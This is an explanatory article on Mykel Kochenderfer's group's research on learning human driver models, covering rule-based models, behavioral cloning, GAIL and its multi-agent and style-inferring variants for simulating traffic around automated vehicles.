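# Mykel Kochenderfer's research on learning human driver models for automated vehicle simulation

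## Why simulated tests of automated vehicles need realistic human drivers

Mykel Kochenderfer is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford University and directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which studies how computer systems can make good decisions under uncertainty. He previously worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where, according to Stanford, his early work on aircraft collision avoidance led to ACAS X, a program to develop new collision avoidance systems. From about 2016, his group built driver models, which are programs that decide how a simulated human-driven vehicle accelerates and steers, and fitted them to recordings of highway traffic. The group aimed to test automated vehicles in simulation among cars that behave as if people were driving them.

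### The arithmetic of road testing

Developers usually evaluate automated vehicles by driving them on real roads. In *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020) argue that these tests are expensive, slow and potentially dangerous, and that they probably cannot show safety with statistical significance. The statistical problem arises because human drivers so rarely kill anyone.

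Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of this is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications so far.

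The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA's) *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for human drivers in the United States in 2025. Setting 3/N equal to that rate, where N is the number of miles driven without a death, gives about 273 million miles. The distance grows as human driving gets safer. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles.

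In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock converted such distances into years. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it, and that is the best case, in which nobody dies. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Strictly, the miles are evidence only about the version of the software that drove them, and developers change their software frequently.

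There is much more evidence from public roads now than in 2016. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance. Injuries are common enough for that difference to be statistically significant, and Kalra and Paddock had allowed that a few million miles might settle such questions for a vehicle that never failed. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the 2025 national rate, which is at best a rough guide to city streets, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, and Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. Its human benchmarks also leave out freeways, the kind of road that Kochenderfer's group modeled. Most importantly, the vehicles drove these miles after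 they had begun to carry passengers. Waymo itself calls the figures retrospective and uses a separate procedure to judge whether a new release is ready.

Before releasing a new version of the software, a developer can run it through many simulated traffic scenes quickly, cheaply and without endangering anyone. The results apply to real roads only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

### Why recorded traffic is not enough

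The simplest way to get human behavior into a simulator is log replay. The simulator takes a recording of real traffic, replaces one recorded car with the automated vehicle, and moves all the others along their recorded paths. The other cars therefore move as people actually drove them. This works as long as the automated vehicle does roughly what the original driver did.

Suppose the original driver held 20 m/s with another car 20 m behind, and the more cautious automated vehicle slows to 15 m/s. The replayed car stays at 20 m/s and hits it four seconds later. The simulator records a crash, though a real driver would have eased off the accelerator. Replay can also make the automated vehicle look better than it should. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the original car merge, the gap opens for the automated vehicle too, however aggressively it approaches.

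In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) tested driver models by replaying recorded traffic around the ego vehicle, the one the model controls. When a standard car-following formula called for a replayed vehicle to brake harder than 2 m/s² to avoid hitting the ego vehicle from behind, the replayed vehicle left its recording and followed the formula. Collisions were still frequent. A hand-written controller that should never have collided did so about as often as their best learned driver, and they suggested this was because the other vehicles could not react fully. They called the collision count "artificially high" and measured hard braking as a second sign of danger.

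A driver model has to respond to situations that never occurred in the recording. It therefore needs a policy, a rule that maps what a driver observes to a probability distribution over actions. The rule gives probabilities because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior*, a review of 200 models, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) distinguish traffic simulation from motion prediction. A prediction model runs on board and forecasts how the current situation will develop. A traffic simulation runs offline and generates a wide range of situations, often to find weaknesses in the automated vehicle's planning software. Its drivers therefore have to remain believable long after the scene has diverged from the recording.

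### Drivers written as rules

Traffic researchers wrote such policies by hand long before anyone learned them from data. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It is the formula behind the emergency braking in Kuefler and colleagues' simulator, and it computes a vehicle's acceleration from its speed *v*, its gap *d* to the vehicle ahead, and the relative speed *r* (the leader's speed minus its own):

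$$a = a_{\max}\left(1-\left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{des}}}\right)^4-\left(\frac{d_{\text{des}}}{d}\right)^2\right), \qquad d_{\text{des}} = d_{\min}+\tau v-\frac{v\,r}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

The first fraction compares the vehicle's speed with the speed the driver would choose on an empty road. The second compares the driver's desired gap, *d*<sub>des</sub>, with the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of a minimum distance *d*<sub>min</sub>, a distance that grows with speed at a rate set by the time gap τ, and a term that lengthens the gap when the vehicle is closing in on the one ahead. The remaining parameters are the maximum acceleration *a*<sub>max</sub> and a comfortable braking rate *b*.

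A car has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². It travels at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another car at the same speed. Its desired gap is 2 + 1 × 20 = 22 m. The speed term is (20/30)⁴ ≈ 0.20 and the gap term is (22/30)² ≈ 0.54, so the car accelerates at 3 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.54), or about 0.8 m/s². If the leader is instead travelling 5 m/s slower, the closing term adds 20.4 m to the desired gap, making it 42.4 m. The gap term rises to 2.0, and the car brakes at about 3.6 m/s². This is well above the comfortable rate of 2 m/s² because that parameter affects the desired gap but does not cap the braking.

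The IDM only models how a driver follows the car ahead. MOBIL, a rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, models the decision to change lanes. It takes the acceleration the driver would gain by changing lanes and adds the gains and losses of the drivers behind in both lanes, multiplied by a "politeness" parameter. The parameter is zero for a driver who considers only their own advantage. The vehicle changes lanes if the total exceeds a threshold and the new follower would not have to brake too hard.

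The parameters of these rules are easy to interpret, the driving is smooth, and the IDM cannot run into the vehicle ahead. This last property is also a defect for safety testing, because some real drivers do run into the vehicle ahead, and an automated vehicle has to cope with them. The basic formula is also deterministic, so two IDM drivers with the same parameters always do the same thing in the same scene. Kuefler and colleagues' rule-based controller tracked the center of its lane, as such controllers usually do, whereas the people in their data often drove off-center.

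A model with only a few parameters can also be accurate on one road and inaccurate on another. *Online Parameter Estimation for Human Driver Behavior Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Senanayake and colleagues, 2020) compared the values in the worked case, which are recommended defaults, with values fitted to recorded driving by least squares. The fitted driver has a desired speed of 17.8 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 0.76 m/s². When this driver is 30 m behind a car and both are moving at 20 m/s, the formula gives braking of 0.9 m/s², whereas the default values gave an acceleration of 0.8 m/s². After five seconds of simulated California traffic, the position error was 7.3 m with the fitted values and 27.8 m with the defaults. On faster German highways, the fitted values gave the larger error, 35.1 m compared with 18.3 m for the defaults.

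### Copying recorded actions

The obvious alternative is to let data determine the whole policy. Behavioral cloning does this by ordinary supervised learning. It takes every recorded moment as a training example, with the situation as the input and the action the human took as the correct answer, and it adjusts a model, often a neural network, until the human actions are as probable as possible under it. Formally, it looks for

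$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\text{human}}}\left[\ell(\pi,s)\right]$$

where ℓ is the penalty for a poor match in situation *s*, and ρ<sub>human</sub> is the distribution of situations that human drivers get into. The weakness lies in that distribution. Once the cloned policy does the driving, its own actions determine which situations come next, and they are no longer the human ones. This gap between training and use is called covariate shift.

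Small steering errors can grow. If a cloned policy steers almost perfectly but leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right, the car drifts sideways by about 17 cm every second at 20 m/s. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 90 cm to spare on each side, so it touches the line after about five seconds. Human drivers correct such a drift early, so the recordings contain very few cars near the edge and heading outward. The policy therefore has almost no examples of how to recover and has to guess how to steer. A bad guess takes the car further out, and the recordings contain no examples beyond the line.

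If the policy has a small chance ε of making a serious mistake at each step and never recovers from one, the expected number of bad steps over T steps is roughly εT²/2. If it corrected every mistake immediately, the number would be about εT. For a ten-second drive at ten steps per second, with ε equal to one in a thousand, that is about five bad steps instead of a tenth of one. A low error on the training data is therefore weak evidence of how well the policy will drive.

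How much this matters depends on the task. In highway car following, the vehicle stays in its lane, so few situations are possible and a recording can cover them. Kochenderfer's group started with this task. In 2016 Wheeler, Robbel and Kochenderfer analyzed probabilistic models of individual drivers. In 2017 Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to data and trained neural networks for car following, including recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier observations. Results were worse when models also had to steer. Kuefler and colleagues cite the 2016 study among their evidence that cloned models of general driving give accurate predictions for a few seconds at most.

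One known remedy is to let the policy drive, ask an expert what the right action would have been in each new situation, and add the answers to the training data. This isn't possible with recorded traffic because no expert is available to ask. The group instead used methods that run the policy in a simulator during training, so that training includes the consequences of its own errors. The main method was Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which rewards a policy when a second network cannot tell its driving from the human data.

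### The recordings and the yardsticks

Most of the group's human driving data came from NGSIM, a public dataset of vehicle paths from the US Federal Highway Administration. It covers two California highways, with 45 minutes of traffic on each, recorded at ten frames per second. The stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles is about 640 m long, with five main lanes and a sixth for entering and leaving. The stretch of Interstate 80 in the San Francisco Bay Area is about 500 m long, with six main lanes and an on-ramp. The data is useful for studying how drivers interact because traffic on both highways builds from free flow to full congestion, and drivers have to respond to one another when vehicles merge. Kuefler and colleagues smoothed the paths and trained only on the cars, leaving out trucks, buses and motorcycles.

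A model trained on NGSIM can learn a good deal about ordinary traffic, but the dataset is too small for it to learn more than a little about how people crash. At 20 m/s, a car crosses the Los Angeles stretch in 32 seconds, so the recording shows little of any one driver. Even with 2,000 vehicles an hour in every lane, both recordings together would contain fewer than 10,000 miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock give a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every half a million miles.

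The group judged its models by two kinds of measurement. The first asks how far a simulated vehicle strays from the recorded one it replaces. Researchers start the simulation from a recorded frame, let the model drive, and compute the root mean square error (RMSE) at a chosen time *H* after the start:

$$\text{RMSE}(H) = \sqrt{\operatorname*{mean}_{p,\,k}\;\bigl[\hat y_{p,k}(H) - y_p(H)\bigr]^2}$$

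*y* is a quantity such as position or speed on the recorded path *p*, and *ŷ* is the same quantity in the *k*-th simulated run, or rollout, of that path. The mean covers every rollout of every path. Kuefler and colleagues, who call this version root-weighted square error, used 20 rollouts per path because their policies act partly at random. Even a perfect model of human driving would not score zero. For example, if the recorded driver changed lanes after three seconds and the simulated driver after five, the error would be large even though both may be driving normally.

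The second kind, emergent measures, describes whole trajectories without requiring a match with any particular driver. Kuefler and colleagues measured the number of lane changes per ten-second trajectory, the share of trajectories with a collision, the time spent more than 1 m outside the road markings, and how often the vehicle braked harder than 3 m/s². The IDM car's braking as it closed in on its slower leader would count as hard. They also compared the distributions of speed, acceleration, turn rate and similar quantities with those in the recordings.

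Position error and collision counts can rank the same driver models differently. In parameter-estimation experiments by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, one of the crudest models kept every vehicle at its starting speed. On the NGSIM dataset, its position error after five seconds was 6.2 m, compared with 7.3 m for the fitted Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). But it produced an average of 113 collisions per scenario, while the IDM produced none.

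## Learning to imitate one driver and a driving style

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced GAIL and tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. In those tests, GAIL imitated programs that had learned the tasks by reinforcement learning. A year later, Kuefler and colleagues used it to imitate human drivers. Their policy drove one car on the NGSIM highways while the surrounding cars followed their recorded trajectories.

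### From observations to actions

The policy receives 51 numbers ten times a second. Eight describe the car and its lane: speed, length, width, distance from the lane center, heading relative to the lane, the lane's curvature, and the distances to the left and right markings. Another 40 come from 20 simulated beams spaced evenly around the car, with a range of 100 m. Each beam gives the distance to the first vehicle it hits and how fast that distance is changing. The last three are flags that switch on when the car collides, leaves the road or reverses.

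The beams work for any arrangement of neighboring cars, but they leave gaps. They are 18 degrees apart, so at 50 m adjacent beams are about 16 m apart, and a car can fit between them undetected. A beam also misses anything behind the first vehicle it hits. Kuefler and colleagues therefore gave the policy a memory. The policy's inputs pass through five feedforward layers, which shrink from 256 units to 32, and then through a recurrent layer of 32 units, which provides the memory. The researchers also trained a version without memory for comparison.

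The researchers left out the car's previous action as an input because policies that received it came to rely on it and gave too little weight to the road. A driver's action is usually close to the one a tenth of a second earlier, so repeating the previous action is an easy shortcut. Replacing the previous action with random noise early in training did not solve the problem.

The network outputs a mean and a variance for both acceleration and turn rate. These define a Gaussian distribution, and the simulator draws the action from it. If the mean acceleration is 0.5 m/s² and the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s², about 95% of the draws fall between 0.1 and 0.9 m/s². The simulator then moves the car using a simple model of vehicle motion, and the cycle repeats.

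### The discriminator and the reward

Behavioral cloning would fit this network directly to the recorded actions. GAIL adds a second network, the discriminator, and repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives in the simulator, which stores every pair of a situation *s* and an action *a*.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these pairs and human ones, and learns to tell them apart.
3. The discriminator's output becomes a reward, and a reinforcement learning update changes the policy to earn more of it.

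Formally, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{human}}\left[\log D_\psi(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log\left(1-D_\psi(s,a)\right)\right]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, ψ is the discriminator's parameters, and *D* is the probability that a pair came from a human. Papers differ on whether high values of *D* indicate the human or the learner. Ho and Ermon assigned high values to the learner, Kuefler and colleagues assigned them to the human, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues returned to Ho and Ermon's convention in their 2020 review. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) reports that most modern implementations assign high values to the expert, as the formula above does.

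The reward for each step is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = -\log\left(1-D_\psi(s,a)\right)$$

An action that the discriminator rates as 10% likely to be human receives a reward of about 0.11. The reward is 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 90%.

The best possible discriminator compares how often each kind of driver produces a pair:

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{human}}(s,a)+\rho_{\pi}(s,a)}$$

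Suppose the policy steers outward near the edge of its lane nine times as often as people do. Then *D* is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, and the car gets a low reward whenever it does so. If the policy matched human driving exactly, *D* would be 0.5 everywhere and no change would improve the policy. Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best discriminator, the objective measures the distance between the policy's and the expert's distributions of situations and actions. The method counters covariate shift because these distributions include situations. GAIL gives a low reward for reaching a situation missing from the recordings, and the update can trace that reward back to the steering that caused it.

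The reward depends on the simulator's response to the car, and the training method treats the simulator as a black box. It can therefore only estimate the effect of a change in the policy from sample drives, and the estimates are noisy. Kuefler and colleagues used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits the damage a bad estimate can do. Each update solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)\right]\le\delta$$

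*A* measures how much better an action did than the policy's average in that situation, so the update makes better-than-average actions more likely. The constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the new policy close to the old one.

GAIL can learn most tasks in a standard robot control set from 200 recorded steps of demonstration, but training can take up to 25 million simulated steps, according to Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

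### The highway test

Kuefler and colleagues tested each model on 1,000 ten-second scenes and ran every scene 20 times. They trained four neural networks, with and without memory, by GAIL and by behavioral cloning. They compared these with three other models:

- A fixed Gaussian draws its actions from the same distribution whatever the situation.
- Mixture regression, an older form of cloning, fits a blend of Gaussians to situations and actions together.
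- A rule-based driver follows the IDM and MOBIL, with a little noise added.

Cloning predicted more accurately than GAIL for about the first two seconds, but then its errors grew while the GAIL policies stayed stable. Of the learned models, only the GAIL policies kept to the road for long stretches, and they collided less often than the others. The GAIL policy with memory came closest to the human rate of lane changes. Memory did little for the cloned policies, so memory alone does not stop errors from building up.

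The GAIL policy with memory still had two flaws. It alternated between small left and right turns on straight road, where a person holds the wheel still. Its average action was close to a human's, but its distributions of turn rate and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) matched the data poorly. It also rarely braked hard, so an automated vehicle would meet fewer sudden stops among these simulated drivers than among the recorded ones.

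A close statistical match to human driving can be misleading. The fixed Gaussian's distributions of speed, acceleration and turn rate were very close to the human ones because it always drove in roughly the average way. But it drove straight ahead, never braked hard and often hit other cars.

The comparison favored GAIL in one respect, because its policies were tested in the simulator they had trained in, whereas the cloned policies had learned only from recordings. The reward probably helped GAIL too, because −log(1 − *D*) is never negative and a training run ended as soon as the car crashed, left the road or reversed. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that such a reward encourages a policy to keep the run going, however low the discriminator scores its behavior. Without discounting, a driver that scores *D* = 0.1 at every step gets a total reward of 10.5 over a full run of 100 steps,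 about as much as one that scores 0.5 and crashes after 15. Staying on the road is therefore weaker evidence of human-like driving than the lane-change rate, which a survival bonus does not explain.

Collision rates were hard to interpret for a different reason. They reflected both how dangerously a model drove and how far it strayed from the recording, because the replayed cars made emergency stops only to avoid hitting the ego vehicle from behind. Suppose the ego vehicle has fallen 10 m behind the position of the driver it replaced, and in the recording another car merged just behind that driver. The merging car now drives into the ego vehicle's side. The rule-based driver cannot prevent this because the IDM responds only to the car ahead, which may explain its own high collision count.

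### Inferring a hidden style

Real drivers differ in lasting ways that no sensor measures directly, such as being patient or pushy for a whole trip. The GAIL policy's random draws don't reproduce these differences because they only vary a car's actions from moment to moment. *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (Morton and Kochenderfer, 2017) represents them with a hidden variable *z*, a pair of numbers that stays constant for each driver.

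Their model has two parts. An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads five seconds of a car's observations and actions and produces a Gaussian distribution *q* over *z*. The policy then receives a value drawn from *q* along with the current situation. Both parts train together by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,z)\right]+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\left[q(z\mid \text{trajectory})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right]$$

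The first part of the loss is behavioral cloning with the style as an extra input. It falls when *z* helps predict the driver's actions. The second part keeps the styles close to a standard Gaussian, so that a simulator can later draw a new style for each car. Its weight λ has to be small, because otherwise matching the standard Gaussian reduces the loss more than describing the driver does. Morton and Kochenderfer raised λ gradually to 0.05.

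The drivers in this experiment were not people. Morton and Kochenderfer generated all the data on an oval track with two 250 m straights, where every car followed the IDM and MOBIL with one of four groups of settings:

| Setting | Aggressive | Speeder | Tailgater | Passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Time gap (s) | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
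| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

At 20 m/s behind a car moving at the same speed, the aggressive driver's desired gap is 6 m and the speeder's is 40 m. Drivers of the same style differed only by a little random noise in their desired speed.

The encoder placed the four styles in largely separate regions of its two-dimensional space, although it was not given the number of styles. The style variable *z* also affected how the policy drove. Cars that started at about 20 m/s on an empty road were traveling at about 10 m/s after five seconds with a passive driver's *z*, 15 m/s with a tailgater's, and close to 30 m/s with a speeder's or an aggressive driver's. The model predicted speed more accurately than two cloned networks without a style variable, but its encoder had received the same five seconds of driving that the policy then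 had to reproduce. One cloned network had received only the five seconds before that, and the other only the current situation. Despite this advantage, the model matched the overall distribution of inverse time to collision (closing speed divided by gap) less well than either cloned network.

These tests covered only the straights, with the turn rate fixed at zero. The policy was still trained by behavioral cloning, and small errors would have carried it off the track. Morton and Kochenderfer said their policies were not yet suitable for simulating real driving and proposed combining the encoder with GAIL.

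### Taking over from a particular driver

Another Stanford group had already added driving styles to GAIL. In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) gave the policy a randomly drawn style code at the start of each run. Another network predicted the code from the resulting driving, and the policy received a higher reward when the prediction was correct, so each code came to represent a different driving style. They trained the policy on laps that people had driven in a racing simulator.

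Choosing a code at random works poorly in a simulator that starts from recorded traffic. If the policy replaces a cautious driver in the middle of a trip and draws an aggressive code, the car's driving style changes abruptly. In *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018) therefore inferred the code from what the driver had just done. Their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, uses an inference network to assign one of four codes to each moment in a stretch of the driver's recorded behavior, called the "burn-in demonstration". The policy then takes over the car and uses the most frequent code for the rest of the run.

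Training combines three terms. The imitation term rewards the policy for driving like the demonstrations. It uses a critic, which outputs an unbounded score instead of a discriminator's probability. Kuefler and Kochenderfer converted this score into an always-positive reward to discourage the policy from ending runs early. The style term requires the inference network to recover the chosen code from the policy's driving, so the policy has to drive differently under different codes. The entropy term pushes the inference network to use all the codes about equally often across drivers.

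The inference network supplies the labels that it later has to recover, so without the entropy term it can achieve a perfect score by giving every driver the same label. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer set the term's weight to zero, the network recovered its labels perfectly, but they had nothing to do with the true styles. The entropy term assumes that all styles are equally common, which suited this oval track but may not suit real traffic.

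They measured agreement with the true styles by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. On demonstrations that the models had not seen, Burn-InfoGAIL scored 0.38, compared with 0.16 for InfoGAIL and 0.24 for Morton and Kochenderfer's encoder followed by a standard clustering method. A classifier trained on the true labels reached 0.95, so the observations contained almost all the information needed to identify the styles, and Burn-InfoGAIL recovered only part of it.

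The encoder scored low despite the clear separation in its own experiment, possibly because the traffic was different. Morton and Kochenderfer had made that comparison on roads where every car had the same style, so no aggressive driver could get stuck behind a passive one. In mixed traffic, an aggressive driver in that position travels at the passive driver's speed.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer then let each model drive from 1,000 starting points for 30 seconds, and measured the share of time it spent in three kinds of trouble:

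| Model | Off the road | In collision | In reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Encoder with cloned policy | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The encoder model kept a suitable speed but could not handle the first bend. Its low collision figure is probably weak evidence of safe driving, since it spent most of its time away from the other cars. Plain GAIL reflected differences in style for about ten seconds and then drifted toward average driving. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest to the original driver's speed and position for the longest time, but InfoGAIL spent less time off the road. The rule-based drivers that all these models were imitating had almost no trouble, whereas Burn-InfoGAIL was off the road for an average of 2.2 seconds in every 30. A single early mistake may account for some of that time. Test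 runs continued after a car left the road, but training runs stopped, so the policy had no practice in getting back.

For human drivers, these results show only that the method can work in principle. The four styles were settings of a formula, differed mainly in speed and following distance, and never changed during a run. In their 2020 review of the group's work, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used human recordings for the other experiments but still reported the oval track for this one. Recorded highway traffic has no style labels, so an inferred style cannot be checked against a true answer.

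Two later papers modeled driving style using human data. In *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator*, Lu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) inferred a continuous style variable for each road user from real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has no style labels. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) obtained labels by having fifteen people drive the same routes in a driving simulator three times, with instructions to be conservative, neutral or aggressive. The average speed of the resulting model rose by 19.8% from the conservative style to the aggressive one. On the oval track, the desired speed had tripled between passive and aggressive drivers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because average speed also depends on the route and the traffic, but they suggest that human styles may be much harder to tell apart than the four on the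 track. Srewa and colleagues tested each of their simulated drivers alone, as the ego vehicle, and did not simulate traffic made up of them.

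## Learning to drive every vehicle on the road

Kuefler and colleagues' policy controlled one car while every other car replayed a recording. To test an automated vehicle, the driver model needs to control all the surrounding cars instead. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that the simplest approach, putting a copy of the trained policy in every car, leads to bad driving when the copies interact, and they trained a policy that controlled up to 100 cars at once.

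### Why copies of a single-car policy fail

GAIL protects against covariate shift only if the policy later drives in the same kind of traffic it trained in. In single-car training, every neighboring car replays a recorded human trajectory. When copies of the policy drive those cars instead, they behave differently, and covariate shift returns.

Kuefler and colleagues' policy, for example, tended to alternate between small left and right turns on straight road. Neighboring cars replayed from recordings do not react to this. But if the same policy also drives a car in the next lane, that car detects a neighbor swaying toward it and away again, which human drivers rarely do. It may swerve or brake in response, which puts the car behind it in an unfamiliar situation. A hundred cars on the five main lanes of the Los Angeles stretch have about 32 m of lane each, so such a disturbance has little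 room to die out.

Adding copies of a policy to a scene makes a serious error more likely, even if the copies never affect one another. If one copy has a 1% chance of a serious error in a 20-second run, the chance of at least one serious error among 100 independent copies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### One policy for a hundred cars

With parameter sharing, all the cars use the same network, but each one acts on its own observations. A single network could instead take in every car's observations and output all their actions, but it would have to grow with the traffic. If each car had its own network, that network would learn only from that car's experience. Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that parameter sharing scaled better than either alternative. They tested it on cooperative tasks, such as a team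 of pursuers trapping evaders on a grid.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined parameter sharing with GAIL and called the result PS-GAIL. The probability of a set of actions by *M* cars is the product of the probabilities for each car:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_M\mid o_1,\dots,o_M)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)$$

Here *o*<sub>i</sub> is what car *i* observes and *a*<sub>i</sub> is its action. The cars behave differently because they observe different things. Gupta and colleagues also gave each agent its own index number, which allows agents that share a network to have lasting roles. The PS-GAIL inputs contain no such number, so two cars with the same history of observations have the same action probabilities.

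The inputs are much like those of the single-car experiment, but they also include the car's current acceleration and turn rate. These nearly reveal the car's previous action, which Kuefler and colleagues had deliberately left out of theirs. The inputs go directly into a recurrent layer of 64 units.

In each training iteration, all the controlled cars drive for up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds. A shared critic scores every observation-action pair, and a single TRPO update uses the pooled results. A full run with 100 cars produces 20,000 pairs, so two runs fill the largest batch of 40,000. Filling that batch with one controlled car would take 200 runs.

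Like the critic in Burn-InfoGAIL, this one gives an unbounded score *D*, and training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\text{human}}\left[D_\psi(o,a)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_\psi(o,a)\right]$$

The critic learns to score human driving high and the policy's driving low. With a suitable limit on how steeply the score can change, the largest possible difference is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. If people always left a gap of 20 m, a perfect discriminator would give policies that leave 30 m and 60 m the same zero probability of being human, which provides no direction for improvement. The Wasserstein distances would be 10 m and 40 m. Without the limit on steepness, the critic could increase the difference indefinitely by multiplying all its scores, so Bhattacharyya and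 colleagues penalized steep changes. They also rescaled the scores to a mean of zero, which on average removed the reward that the single-car policy received at every step just for staying in the run.

The critic has no memory and scores each moment separately. Bhattacharyya and colleagues considered a recurrent critic but saw a problem with both ways of using it. If it scored every step, it overfitted and gave large negative scores even to cars that drove much like people. If it scored only whole runs, training would have to determine which of 200 actions had led to a single score.

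Training many cars together is also difficult because every update to the policy changes how all the neighbors drive, so what the policy learned in one iteration may be out of date in the next. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. They added 10 controlled cars every 200 iterations, so the policy controlled about 50 cars by the end of the first 1,000 iterations. The remaining cars replayed recordings of human drivers, so most of the policy's neighbors drove realistically early in training, when the policy itself drove worst. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy for another 200 iterations with 100 controlled cars and raised the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, from 0.95 to 0.99. This extended the policy's effective planning horizon from about 2 seconds to about 10.

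The method makes three assumptions, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave examples of how real traffic violates them:

- **All cars have the same observations and actions.** Real vehicles differ in how fast they can accelerate.
- **A car's reward depends only on the situation and its own action.** A real driver may want to change lanes only if other drivers are not doing so.
- **All cars have the same reward function.** People differ in how much they care about a smooth ride or distance from other cars.

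They argued that the assumptions often hold approximately. The second assumption is most doubtful when drivers compete for space. If two cars on either side of a gap both start to move into it, each can react a tenth of a second later, but neither car's reward accounts for the other's simultaneous move.

### The test with a hundred cars

Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained three PS-GAIL policies and three single-car GAIL policies, and averaged the results of 10,000 rollouts with 100 controlled cars. Each rollout lasted up to 20 seconds. The PS-GAIL cars stayed closer to the recorded positions, lane offsets and speeds, and their advantage grew over time. They also collided, left the road and braked hard less often. The results appear only as plots, so the sizes of these differences can only be estimated.

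In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of cars each policy controlled and let the rest replay their recordings. The single-car policy's error rose rapidly as it controlled more cars, while PS-GAIL's error rose much more slowly. This is the best evidence for the covariate-shift explanation, because the single-car policy stayed the same and only the cars around it changed.

PS-GAIL outperformed a policy that had never driven among its own copies, but this does not show that its traffic is human-like. In a 20-second rollout, 100 cars driving at 20 m/s cover a combined distance of about 25 miles, so 10,000 rollouts amount to about 250,000 miles. At the rate Kalra and Paddock give, human drivers would have about one reported crash in every two experiments of this size. A collision rate high enough to show up on a plot is therefore far above the human rate.

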